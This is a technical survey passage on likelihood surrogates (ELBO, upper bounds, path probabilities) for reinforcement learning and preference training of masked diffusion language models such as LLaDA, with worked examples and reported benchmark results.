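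Reinforcement learning uses the surrogate mainly through probability ratios, where a constant error would cancel. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) plots token ratios on GSM8K after one policy update, computed with both d1's estimate and the ELBO. The ELBO ratios scattered widely, while d1's ratios were biased and could differ substantially from them. The errors evidently do not cancel, although the plot compares the two surrogates with each other and not with the true ratio. Tang and colleagues also point out that exponentiation magnifies errors in the log-probability. An error of 0.5 nats, for example, can change a ratio from 1 to 1.65, which is past the upper clipping limit of 1.5 in their plot. Their method drops the ratio but can still use the single-pass estimate for the log-likelihood.

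A theorem in *d-TreeRPO* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the error could shrink as training proceeds. It shows that the more confident the model is, the less a token's single-pass probability can differ from its probability along a decoding order. If both probabilities are at least 0.9, their logarithms differ by at most 0.11, because both lie between 0.9 and 1. Pan and colleagues therefore add a loss that makes the model more confident late in training, when it has less need to explore. The error may not shrink for bad answers, because training lowers the probabilities of their tokens, and the theorem's limit on the error grows without bound as a probability approaches zero.

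A biased surrogate can support useful training. Opinions of the single-pass estimate are mostly poor, and *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* calls it "severely biased". But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models*, kept d1's estimate without the prompt masking and gained 4.9 points on GSM8K and 8.4 on MATH500 over LLaDA-8B, reaching what were then the best results for a model of its kind. Their recipe also included supervised training and hints from correct solutions, so only part of the gain can be credited to the estimate.

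### Which distribution the decoder samples from

Even an exact ELBO would describe the wrong sampler for most deployed models. The decoder that Wang and colleagues used for training and testing SPG is typical. It divides an answer of 256 tokens into eight blocks of 32 and completes them from left to right. In each pass it predicts every masked token in the current block and keeps the two predictions with the highest probability, so an answer takes 128 passes. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, write the distribution behind such a decoder as a product over steps. With $z_t$ for the partly masked answer before step $t$ and $U_t$ for the positions revealed in it,

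$$\prod_t\; m_\theta(U_t\mid z_t)\prod_{i\in U_t}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid z_t).$$

The factor $m_\theta$ is the rule for choosing positions, which depends on the network's confidence and therefore on its parameters. The random-mask ELBO replaces this rule with a uniformly random choice.

The two rules give the network very different contexts. At a masking rate of one half, a random mask over 256 tokens matches the block decoder's pattern (earlier blocks complete, later blocks blank) with probability at most $2^{-221}$. Almost all the contexts in which the ELBO scores tokens at that rate therefore never occur during decoding. This mismatch exists before any training, so it is not itself exploitation. But it creates more opportunities for exploitation, because an update can lower a bad answer's ELBO by worsening predictions in contexts that never occur during decoding, without changing what the model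 writes.

The mismatch also hurts supervised training, where no rewards or bad answers are involved. In *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, on 2,000 worked solutions so that it would reason step by step without being prompted to. With random masks, it reached 45.1 percent on MATH500. With the same amount of computation, masks that followed 16-token blocks from left to right gave 52.6 percent, and masks that followed the model's own confidence order gave 54.4 percent. Most of the improvement came from the left-to-right structure. In a model whose architecture already imposes blocks of four tokens, the confidence order added only about one point.

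Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in reinforcement learning. Their block-wise masking picks a random block, leaves the earlier blocks almost intact, fully masks the later ones, and masks random tokens inside the chosen block. They tested this masking with two surrogates for answers with a negative advantage: an approximate upper bound, and a mixture of that bound with the ELBO. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three answer lengths.

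| Surrogate for bad answers | Masking | Countdown | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | Random | 45.4 | 36.7 |
| Upper bound | Block-wise | 69.3 | 36.7 |
| Mixture | Random | 62.8 | 36.9 |
| Mixture | Block-wise | 69.9 | 38.4 |

With the upper bound, changing only the masks added 24 points on Countdown and nothing on MATH500. This may be partly because training had less to add on MATH500, where the best of these models is about 7 points above the untrained one, compared with about 52 on Countdown. Some of the Countdown gain could also come from lower noise rather than a better match with the decoder, since block-wise masks are less varied than random ones and Wang and colleagues also credit them with steadier estimates. The smaller effect of the masks with the mixture, which is easier to estimate from a few samples, is consistent with this explanation.

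Block-wise masking still assumes a random order inside each block, so it removes only part of the mismatch. Despite the remaining mismatch, the trained models still outperformed models trained with other methods by a large margin when Wang and colleagues changed the decoder by using a different block size, removing the blocks or revealing tokens at random.

### Scoring the path that produced the answer

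Reinforcement learning has an advantage that supervised training lacks, which is that the program can record the order in which the model revealed each token. Call the whole sequence of partial answers a path, $z$. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, set out why the path is enough for a policy gradient. Every path ends in one answer, so the average reward over answers equals the average reward over paths, and

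$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $y$ is the answer at the end of the path and $R(y)$ its reward. The probability of a path is a product of factors that the network supplies, so nothing in this expression is intractable.

Path methods leave out the sum over all the other paths to the same answer, but this does not bias the gradient. Paths are sampled with the probability that the model takes them, so averaging over samples accounts for the missing sum. In the two-token model, this gives each order its exact weight, whereas the ELBO weights the orders equally.

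The omission matters when training needs the probability of the answer itself. A path is never more probable than the answer it leads to, so its log-probability is another lower bound on the answer's log-probability. Lowering it may shift probability to a different path that ends in the same bad answer. Fresh samples correct this, because the model then takes the other path more often and training penalizes that path too, but several updates on one batch do not. For example, if the probabilities of the two orders that generate AA change from 0.25 each to 0.49 and 0.01, the answer's total probability stays at 0.5 and its ratio is 1. The path ratios are 1.96 and 0.04, and clipping acts on those.

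Computation is the main obstacle to exact scoring, which takes one pass per decoding step. *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that storing the partial answers also takes memory in proportion to the number of steps. TraceRL, the method that Wang, Yang and colleagues built on their supervised experiment, merges neighboring steps and scores their tokens together. Raajesh and colleagues merge 128 steps into 32 segments of about eight tokens and score only 12 of the segments. Merging steps applies d1's independence assumption within each segment. The estimate would match d1's if the whole answer were one segment, and would be exact if each decoding step had its own.

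Other methods save computation by training on only some of the steps. AGRPO, the algorithm in *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models*, samples steps so that the gradient stays unbiased. It raised LLaDA's accuracy by 59.4 points on Countdown and 69.7 on Sudoku. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) selects the steps at which the model is least certain.

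Many path methods also drop the factor $m_\theta$ and score only the tokens. Kunde and colleagues show that this is correct if the choice of positions does not depend on the parameters, but they use the shortened formula with confidence-based decoding, where the choice does depend on them. Raajesh and colleagues construct a small problem in which the token-only gradient is zero along a direction that would increase the reward. An update in that direction changes only the order in which the decoder reveals tokens, not the token predictions. They fix this by sampling positions at random, with the more confident ones more likely, so that the choice has a probability that training can adjust.

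With answers of 256 tokens, their method scored 85.9 percent on GSM8K and 42.2 on MATH500. An earlier path method with merged steps and no position term scored 83.3 and 39.1. SPG, which uses likelihood bounds instead of paths, scored 83.9 and 40.0. On these math tests, path probabilities improved on the bounds only when the method included the position term. That gain is hard to judge on GSM8K because the 83.9 comes from a rerun of SPG's public code, and the original result was 86.1.

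Recorded paths exist only for answers that the model has just written. For other text, someone has to reconstruct an order by running the decoder over it. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this for their 2,000 solutions and describe it as a substantial effort. Preference training starts from stored pairs of answers. LLaDA 1.5 used 350,000 such pairs, and its developers used the ELBO instead of reconstructing orders.

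## Preference pairs scored by a variational bound

Every DPO example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, which the loss pushes down. When ELBOs replace the log-probabilities in the loss, training can lower the rejected answer's bound without lowering its probability.

### How a looser bound widens the margin

In the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\hat s)$, the margin $\hat s$ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods, it equals the true margin plus an error of

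$$\beta\big[\Delta D(y_l)-\Delta D(y_w)\big],$$

where $D$ is the variational gap and $\Delta$ stands for the trained model's value minus the frozen reference model's value.

Both differences start at zero because the two models are identical before the first update. Even a model whose ELBO lies 40 nats below the log-likelihood begins with the correct margin, and any later error comes from changes in that gap during training. The error can be larger for the rejected answer, because a gap can widen without limit but cannot shrink below zero.

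Suppose that training widens the gap on a rejected answer by 10 nats and changes nothing else. With $\beta=0.2$, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model's probability of writing each answer has not changed. Ten nats is not large compared with the starting gap of about 37 nats that Ivanov and colleagues' measurement implies for a 256-token answer.

The gradient of the loss shows what happens next:

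$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\hat s)\,\big[\nabla\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-\hat s)$ gives less weight to pairs with a large margin. In the example it drops from 0.50 to 0.12, so the pair loses about three quarters of its influence even though the model has learned nothing from it. This limits exploitation, because the incentive to widen the gap further also shrinks, but the pair may stay unlearned. In reinforcement learning, a bad answer that the model keeps writing appears in new samples and receives a negative advantage again. DPO has no such correction, because it trains on stored pairs and doesn't sample from the current model.

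### LLaDA 1.5 and noise in the margin

Zhu and colleagues made LLaDA 1.5, which appeared in May 2025, by training the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. They collected the pairs internally, removed duplicates and low-quality samples, and ranked the rest with a reward model. They also replaced some of the preferred answers with the output of stronger language models. About 35 percent of the data is creative writing, 18 percent is factual questions and 14 percent is mathematics. Training took about 405 H100 GPU hours, less than 0.5 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

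Their main concern was estimation noise, which raises the average loss because $\log\sigma$ is concave. If the exact margin is 0 and the estimate is 2 or −2 with equal probability, the loss is 0.13 half the time and 2.13 the other half. The average is 1.13, compared with 0.69 at the exact margin.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the margin controls both kinds of damage:

$$|\text{bias of the loss}|\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big],\qquad \text{variance from mask sampling}\le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big].$$

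The outer averages run over preference pairs. The first inequality holds because the slope of $\log\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, so an error in the margin changes the loss by at most the size of that error. The curvature of $\log\sigma$ is at most one quarter, which limits the bias to one eighth of the variance. Both inequalities bound the distance to the loss with exact ELBOs, not to the loss with exact likelihoods.

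Three changes to the sampling reduce the variance. The first is to draw more masks. The second concerns how to spend a fixed number of samples. If the program draws $n_t$ masking rates and $n_y$ masks at each rate, the variance is

$$\frac{V_t}{n_t}+\frac{V_y}{n_t\,n_y},$$

where $V_t$ measures how much the result varies between rates and $V_y$ how much it varies between masks at the same rate. The second term depends only on the total number of samples, so it is best to use a new rate for every mask.

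The third change is to score the trained model and the reference model on the same masks, so that much of the noise cancels in the difference between their ELBOs. At the first step the two models are identical, so the noise cancels completely. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, but statisticians usually call it common random numbers.

They tested each change by retraining the model. In the table below, HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult open-ended requests, with a language model judging the answers.

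| Rates × masks per rate | Same masks for both models | Variance of margin | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
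| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |

Using more samples and more masking rates mostly reduced the variance. The measured variances are rough, since they come from eight repeated estimates on each of 128 pairs, and the fall from 44.0 to 2.2 with four times as many samples is much steeper than the theory predicts.

The run without shared masks is harder to explain by variance alone. Its margin was about a thousand times as noisy as in the matching run with shared masks, yet it lost only 0.8 points on GSM8K and had the best Arena-Hard score of all. This may be partly because the reference model's noise reaches the gradient only through the weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The gradient's measured variance rose only from 2.5 to 10.6. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may also expose the model to more varied data.

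The final version uses eight samples and scored higher than its predecessor on all nine main benchmarks, with gains from 0.1 points on MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations, to 4.7 points on GSM8K. Scores changed little on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and fell from 37.0 to 35.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Zhu and colleagues chose the best decoding settings separately for each model and benchmark. Training on the preferred answers from stronger models could also have improved LLaDA by itself, and there is no comparison run that trains on those answers alone.

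### Whether the bound stays close to the likelihood

None of the three changes affects the variational gap, so LLaDA 1.5 depends on the premise that the gap is negligible.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the premise. They cite work from 2015 and 2020, mainly on images, for the claim that the ELBO of a well-trained diffusion model has negligible bias when the generation steps are infinitely small. For masked text, infinitely small steps mean that the model reveals one token at a time in random order. The two-token model works that way and can still have a gap of any size. Small steps are therefore not enough, and the claim must depend on how well the model fits its data.

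Their other reason is that the DPO loss is symmetric and smooth, which should help limit the effect of the approximation. Symmetry cancels an error that changes equally on both answers, but not one that grows only on the rejected answer, and the gradient pushes the two ELBOs in opposite directions. Smoothness prevents a small error in the margin from causing a large error in the loss, but it doesn't keep the error in the margin small.

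Zhu and colleagues measured the variance of the margin on a model partway through preference training, but they did not measure the variational gap before or after training. The benchmark gains are some evidence that the approximation was good enough, because looser bounds alone would not be expected to help the model solve more math problems. Training also used only about 5,500 updates at a low learning rate, which left less room for the gap to change. But a model can improve on benchmarks even if a substantial part of its margin growth is error.

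### A loss that a looser bound cannot reduce

Shankar (2026), in *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, objects on principle to substituting ELBOs for log-likelihoods in preference training. In pretraining, the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which training should raise. The difference between two ELBOs is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difference between the log-likelihoods, so improving one does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

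Shankar's alternative needs a numerical reward for each answer. For answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\big(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\Delta_r\big)^2.$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ are the differences between the two answers' log-probabilities under the trained and reference models, and $\Delta_r$ is the difference between their rewards, suitably scaled. The loss is zero when the change from $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to $\Delta_\theta$ equals $\Delta_r$. The log-probabilities are unknown, but each lies between the ELBO and an evidence upper bound (EUBO). These bounds give a range for the expression in brackets, and training minimizes the square of the value in that range furthest from zero.

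A looser bound widens the range, so it can never lower this loss. That removes the incentive to exploit the gap, provided that the program computes both bounds accurately. However, wide bounds can make the worst-case loss much higher than the true loss, and training then does more to tighten the bounds than to improve the answers.

Shankar compared the methods on stored answers that LLaDA-8B had produced during an earlier reinforcement learning run. DPO on ELBOs reached 58.2 percent accuracy on GSM8K. The squared loss reached 63.1 percent with ELBOs alone and 68.5 percent with the worst-case version. Comparing the two squared-loss results is more useful because they differ only in how they treat the likelihood. On MATH500, switching to the worst-case version added only 0.6 points.

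However, Shankar reports that LLaDA-8B scored 68.7 to 78.2 percent on GSM8K before any of this training, depending on answer length. No method trained on the stored answers exceeded the lowest of these scores, so the GSM8K comparison mostly shows which method lowered the score least. Shankar also does not measure the gap, and the advantage of the worst-case loss could come from its more cautious updates.

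### Larger models and unpaired labels

Bie and colleagues have since applied the ELBO version of DPO to much larger models. They used it as the last stage of training for LLaDA2.0, whose two versions have 16 and 100 billion parameters. They built a set of 1.5 million pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. They estimated each ELBO from a single sample, whereas LLaDA 1.5 used eight.

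A single sample gives more information in LLaDA2.0 than in LLaDA-8B. LLaDA2.0 generates text in blocks from left to right, and one sample masks tokens in every block at once, while the network predicts each block's masked tokens with the earlier blocks intact. The bound therefore also resembles how the model generates text, which reduces decoder mismatch. It still assumes a random order within each block, while the decoder reveals the tokens whose predictions pass a confidence threshold.

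LLaDA2.0-flash, the larger version, averages 73.18 across 47 benchmarks, close to the 73.60 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an autoregressive model. This shows that a model trained with DPO on ELBOs can be strong at that scale. The score is only weak evidence of how good the likelihood approximation is, because it reflects the whole training process, including the conversion of an already capable autoregressive model.

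Pairs are expensive to collect, and many services only record whether a user liked a single answer. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted the ELBO approach to such labels. Their method, ELBO-KTO, builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For an answer with label $s=+1$ if it is desirable and $s=-1$ if it is not, the loss is

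$$\lambda_s\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta s\,[\Delta\mathrm{ELBO}(y)-b]\big)\Big).$$

The constant $\lambda_s$ weights each kind of label, and $b$ is the average of $\Delta\mathrm{ELBO}$ over the current batch. The loss on an undesirable answer falls when its ELBO falls relative to that average, so a wider gap lowers the loss, as in DPO.

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B in two separate runs, one on about 13,500 labeled answers from a public collection and the other on 61,100 pairs from another collection, which they split into single answers. A language model judge preferred the trained model to the original in 65.9 and 62.3 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half. LLaDA 1.5 scored 57.2 and 60.3 percent on the same prompts, though its training data were less similar to them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.5 to 82.8 percent after the second run. A theorem bounds the bias of their loss,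 but it also treats the exact ELBO as the correct value, and they list the method's reliance on the ELBO as a limitation.

Jindal and colleagues found that removing desirable answers from the training data hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones. This pattern may come from the loss rather than the surrogate, since, as they point out, earlier work on Kahneman–Tversky optimization had already found it. It is therefore not clear evidence of exploitation, although one would expect the same pattern if pushing down a lower bound helped training less than raising it.

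### Image models, where the method began

Wallace and colleagues introduced DPO on a variational bound for image generation in 2023, under the name Diffusion-DPO. Image diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, using a network that predicts the noise in a partly noisy image. Many sequences of intermediate images can end in the same picture, so the picture's exact likelihood is intractable for much the same reason as the likelihood of a masked diffusion model's answer.

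*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets out the derivation, which begins with a margin averaged over the sequences by which the model could have produced each picture. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex, moving the average outside it gives an upper bound on the loss, by Jensen's inequality. The distribution over those sequences is still intractable, so the derivation replaces it with the process that adds noise to a finished picture. This approximation can err in either direction, so the final formula is not strictly an upper bound on the original loss.

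After the replacement, the average margin is a difference of ELBOs, as in LLaDA 1.5. Training then draws one noise level at a time. If $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a picture and $\hat\epsilon$ the network's prediction of it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta[\mathcal L^w-\mathcal L^l]\big),\qquad \mathcal L=\tfrac12\|\hat\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2-\tfrac12\|\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}-\epsilon\|^2.$$

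A lower denoising error corresponds to a higher ELBO, but only loosely in practice, because programs often weight all noise levels equally, whereas the ELBO requires particular weights.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked the denoising error on preferred and rejected pictures while training Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model. The margin grew as intended, but only because the error rose faster on the rejected pictures than on the preferred ones. With longer training, the model's pictures developed oversaturated colors and texture artifacts, and two automatic measures of human preference rose at first and then leveled off or declined.

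Their explanation comes from the overlap between the two gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected errors, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on the rejected picture. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred error by about

$$-\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

The first term reduces the error on the preferred picture. The second increases it whenever the two gradients point in similar directions, because the step that makes the model worse at one picture then makes it worse at the other too. Fu and colleagues therefore reduce $\lambda$ during training so that the total change is not positive:

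$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}.$$

Fu and colleagues limit the result to between 0 and 1 and use the full weight when the gradients do not conflict. Computing the gradients with respect to all the network's parameters would make each training step about 72 percent slower, so they use gradients with respect to the network's output. The constant $\mu$ adds a safety margin for this shortcut. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and they note that it weakens when the loss surface is strongly curved.

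With the safeguard, the error decreased for both the preferred and the rejected pictures. The table shows ImageReward, an automatic score trained on human judgements of pictures, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |

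On the smaller model, the safeguard's large gain only brought results close to those of supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't train against rejected pictures. This makes sense because Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 for that model, which gives the rejected picture a tenth of its usual weight if the two gradients are equal. On SDXL, supervised fine-tuning made results worse, and the safeguard added little to ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

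The experiment cannot establish that the rising errors are exploitation, although they look like it. Denoising error is the surrogate, up to the weighting, so the curves show that the surrogate fell for both pictures but not whether the true likelihoods fell too.

### A fault that exact DPO shares

The preferred answer can lose probability even when DPO uses exact likelihoods. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods, so it improves if both fall and the rejected answer's falls further.

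Suppose that increasing one shared parameter by a small unit raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 nat and that of the rejected answer by 3. To widen the margin, gradient descent must decrease the parameter. The preferred answer then loses 1 nat and the rejected answer loses 3, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. This can easily happen when the two answers are similar, such as a correct solution and a faulty one that differ in a single step. Fu and colleagues made the same calculation with denoising errors instead of log-probabilities.

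The problem was known before anyone applied DPO to diffusion language models. Fu and colleagues compare their safeguard with DPOP, an earlier rule that protects the preferred answer. DPOP was designed for autoregressive language models, which have exact likelihoods and therefore no variational gap. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, which lacks exact likelihoods, DPOP raised the ImageReward score of Diffusion-DPO from 0.17 to 0.37, so it removed part of the fault.

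The next table shows three ways to increase the difference between two answers' ELBOs by 10 nats. All figures are changes in nats since the start of training.

| What happens | Preferred: log-likelihood | Preferred: gap | Rejected: log-likelihood | Rejected: gap | ELBOs (preferred, rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended learning | +4 | 0 | −6 | 0 | +4, −6 |
| Fault of DPO itself | −5 | 0 | −15 | 0 | −5, −15 |
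| Exploitation | 0 | +5 | 0 | +15 | −5, −15 |

ELBOs alone are not enough to distinguish DPO's own fault from exploitation of the bound. DPO's fault lowers the actual likelihood of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, whereas exploitation leaves their relative likelihood unchanged.

Protecting the preferred answer reduces both risks, but to different degrees. The log-likelihood is never below the ELBO, so if the preferred answer's ELBO does not fall, its log-likelihood can drop by no more than the initial gap between the two. The rejected answer's gap can still widen, and the safeguard reduces that risk only indirectly, by giving the rejected answer less weight.

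Separating the two cases would require computing the exact likelihood of both answers before and after preference training. Ivanov and colleagues' method of summing over all the orders would make this possible for a model that writes in blocks of four tokens, which have 24 orders each. But a block of 32 tokens, the size LLaDA2.0 uses, has about $2.6\times10^{35}$ orders.

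## Two remedies tested on LLaDA-8B: an upper bound and self-distillation

Training can lower a bad answer's ELBO by widening the variational gap. Two methods that try to prevent this have been tested on LLaDA-8B. SPG (sandwiched policy gradient), which Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, replaces the ELBO on bad answers with an upper bound. DiPOD, which Jiang and colleagues published in June 2026, adds a term to each update that pulls the ELBO back toward the likelihood.

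### A bound from above

For a group of $g$ answers, SPG sets each advantage $A_j$ to the answer's reward minus the group's average and maximizes

$$\frac1g\sum_{j=1}^{g}A_j\,S(y_j),\qquad S=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ELBO}&\text{if }A_j\ge 0,\\ \mathrm{EUBO}&\text{if }A_j<0.\end{cases}$$

The EUBO (evidence upper bound) is never below the log-likelihood, so multiplying it by a negative advantage gives a term no higher than the exact one. The objective therefore can never exceed the one with exact likelihoods. Loosening either bound lowers the objective, which removes the incentive to exploit the gap between the bound and the likelihood.

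The upper bound comes from the same average as the ELBO. Let $w=\pi_\theta(y,z)/q(z\mid y)$, where $z$ is again the order in which the tokens appeared. The average of $w$ under $q$ is exactly $\pi_\theta(y)$. Raising a positive number to a power $\alpha\ge1$ is a convex operation, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $w^\alpha$ is at least the average of $w$ to the power $\alpha$. Taking logarithms gives the Rényi bound:

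$$\log\pi_\theta(y)\;\le\;\frac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^\alpha\big].$$

When $\alpha=1$, the two sides are equal, but the right-hand side is as hard to compute as the likelihood. It averages a product of hundreds of factors inside a single logarithm, and a few rare orders can dominate that average.

Wang and colleagues simplify it by treating one token at a time. A token matters at only one step, when the model replaces its mask, so for a single token the product shrinks to one factor. For a whole answer of $L$ tokens, they add up the one-token terms and pay for the separation with a constant $C$:

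$$\log\pi_\theta(y)\le U(y)+C,\qquad U(y)=\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y_t^i=\text{mask}]}{t}\;\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_t)^\alpha\right].$$

The constant doesn't depend on the parameters, so it has no gradient, and SPG leaves it out and lowers $U$.

Without $C$, $U$ is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. In the two-token model, the two orders can give AA probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, for a true probability of 0.25. With $\alpha=1$, $U$ corresponds to a probability of 0.22, which is too low. $C$ is zero once $\alpha$ is at least the number of tokens, so $U$ is then an upper bound by itself. With $\alpha=2$, it corresponds to 0.31. A 256-token answer would need $\alpha\ge256$ for this guarantee, but SPG uses values from 1 to 2.

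For such values, with $S$ evenly spaced masking steps, the constant is $(L^2/\alpha)\ln S$. This is about 212,000 nats for $L=256$ tokens, $S=128$ steps and $\alpha=1.5$, and it grows without limit as $S$ increases. The log-probability of an answer that the model wrote itself is typically within a few hundred nats of zero, so the inequality is true but far too loose to force a bad answer's likelihood down.

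### What the approximate bound does to the gradient

The better argument for SPG is that the gradient of $U$ concentrates on the larger probabilities, which matter more for the likelihood. Wang and colleagues show that this happens because $U$ weights each context in which the network predicts a token in proportion to $\pi_\theta^\alpha$, whereas the ELBO weights all contexts equally.

For a token with probability 0.7 in one context and 0.1 in the other, the gradients of $U$ with respect to log-odds at $\alpha=1.5$ are 0.28 in the first context and 0.05 in the second. The ELBO's gradients are 0.15 and 0.45. Using $U$ to push down a bad answer therefore mostly lowers the token's log-odds in the context where the model is still likely to produce it.

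The correction is incomplete because it weights predictions token by token, while the likelihood depends on whole orders. In one order, the model predicts the first A with probability 0.74 and then the second with 0.66, which gives AA a probability of 0.49. In the other, it predicts the second A with probability 0.50 and then the first with 0.02, which gives AA a probability of 0.01. The exact gradient weights the predictions in the first order by 0.98 and those in the other by 0.02. With $\alpha=1$, $U$ has nearly the same weights for the first token, 0.97 and 0.03, but 0.57 and 0.43 for the second.

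$U$ can give the wrong gradient even when the ELBO's gap is zero. In the two-token model that copies the visible token with 90 percent accuracy, both orders give AA a probability of 0.45, so the exact gradient weights every prediction by 0.5. But the model predicts an A with probability 0.5 when both tokens are masked and 0.9 when the other A is visible, so $U$ with $\alpha=1$ assigns weights of 0.36 and 0.64. The same error occurs whenever tokens depend on one another, as they do in any real text.

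### Why the estimate is biased

The ELBO is an average of logarithms, so a few random masks estimate it without bias. $U$ contains the logarithm of an average, and because the logarithm is concave, estimating that average first makes its logarithm too low in expectation, as Wang and colleagues note.

Suppose a token again has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 in two equally common contexts, and $\alpha=1$. The exact value of the upper bound is $\ln 0.4=-0.92$. An estimate from one random context is either −0.36 or −2.30. These average −1.33, the same as the ELBO. An estimate from two random contexts averages −1.12. With few samples, much of the difference between the upper and lower bounds disappears.

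SPG uses two masks per answer to save memory. If only one mask hides a given token, the sum inside the logarithm has a single term, and the gradient for that token is the gradient of its log-probability. The extra weight on larger probabilities appears only for tokens that both masks hide.

Wang and colleagues also tried an unbiased alternative based on the inequality $\log x\le x-1$, which removes the logarithm but loosens the bound. With $\alpha=1.5$, average accuracy fell from 66.8 to 52.9 percent on Countdown and from 36.7 to 33.5 percent on MATH500. They kept the biased estimate.

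Their preferred version scores bad answers with an equal mixture of $U$ and the ELBO. The ELBO is steadier when there are few samples, and it provides some gradient for low-probability predictions, where $U$ provides almost none. They prove that, for each parameter, some mixing weight gives a lower gradient variance than either bound alone. They fix the weight at 0.5 instead of computing the best one, but the gradients in their training runs were still smaller and steadier with the mixture.

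The mixture is neither an upper nor a lower bound, so it loses the formal guarantee. It also brings back part of the loophole, because the objective still rewards lowering a bad answer's ELBO, at half weight.

### How much the choice of surrogate matters

SPG's headline gains over earlier methods, such as 18.4 points on Countdown and 27.0 on Sudoku, come from several changes, including the block-wise masks. A separate experiment changes only how SPG treats answers with a negative advantage. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The Sudoku prompts include three solved examples.

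| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 31.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Approximate upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

The mixture beat the ELBO on all four tests, as expected if lowering the ELBO wastes part of each update. On Sudoku, the reward rose quickly with the ELBO but leveled off early. With the upper bound, it rose more slowly and less steadily but reached a higher level. The mixture was fast and stable. Wang and colleagues attribute the ELBO's early plateau to its being a lower bound, since lowering a lower bound does not necessarily lower the likelihood.

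However, the ELBO version achieves 71 to 95 percent of the mixture's improvement over the untrained model, depending on the test. Penalizing bad answers through the ELBO also beats ignoring them by 21.6 points on Countdown. That gain would be hard to explain if the penalty had mostly widened the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood without changing the likelihood itself. Exploitation in these runs was therefore probably partial at most.

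The remaining differences are also uncertain. The Countdown test has 256 puzzles, so the mixture's lead of 2.8 points is about seven puzzles. On MATH500 the mixture leads by five problems out of 500, and at 128 tokens the ELBO scored higher, at 35.8 percent against 33.4.

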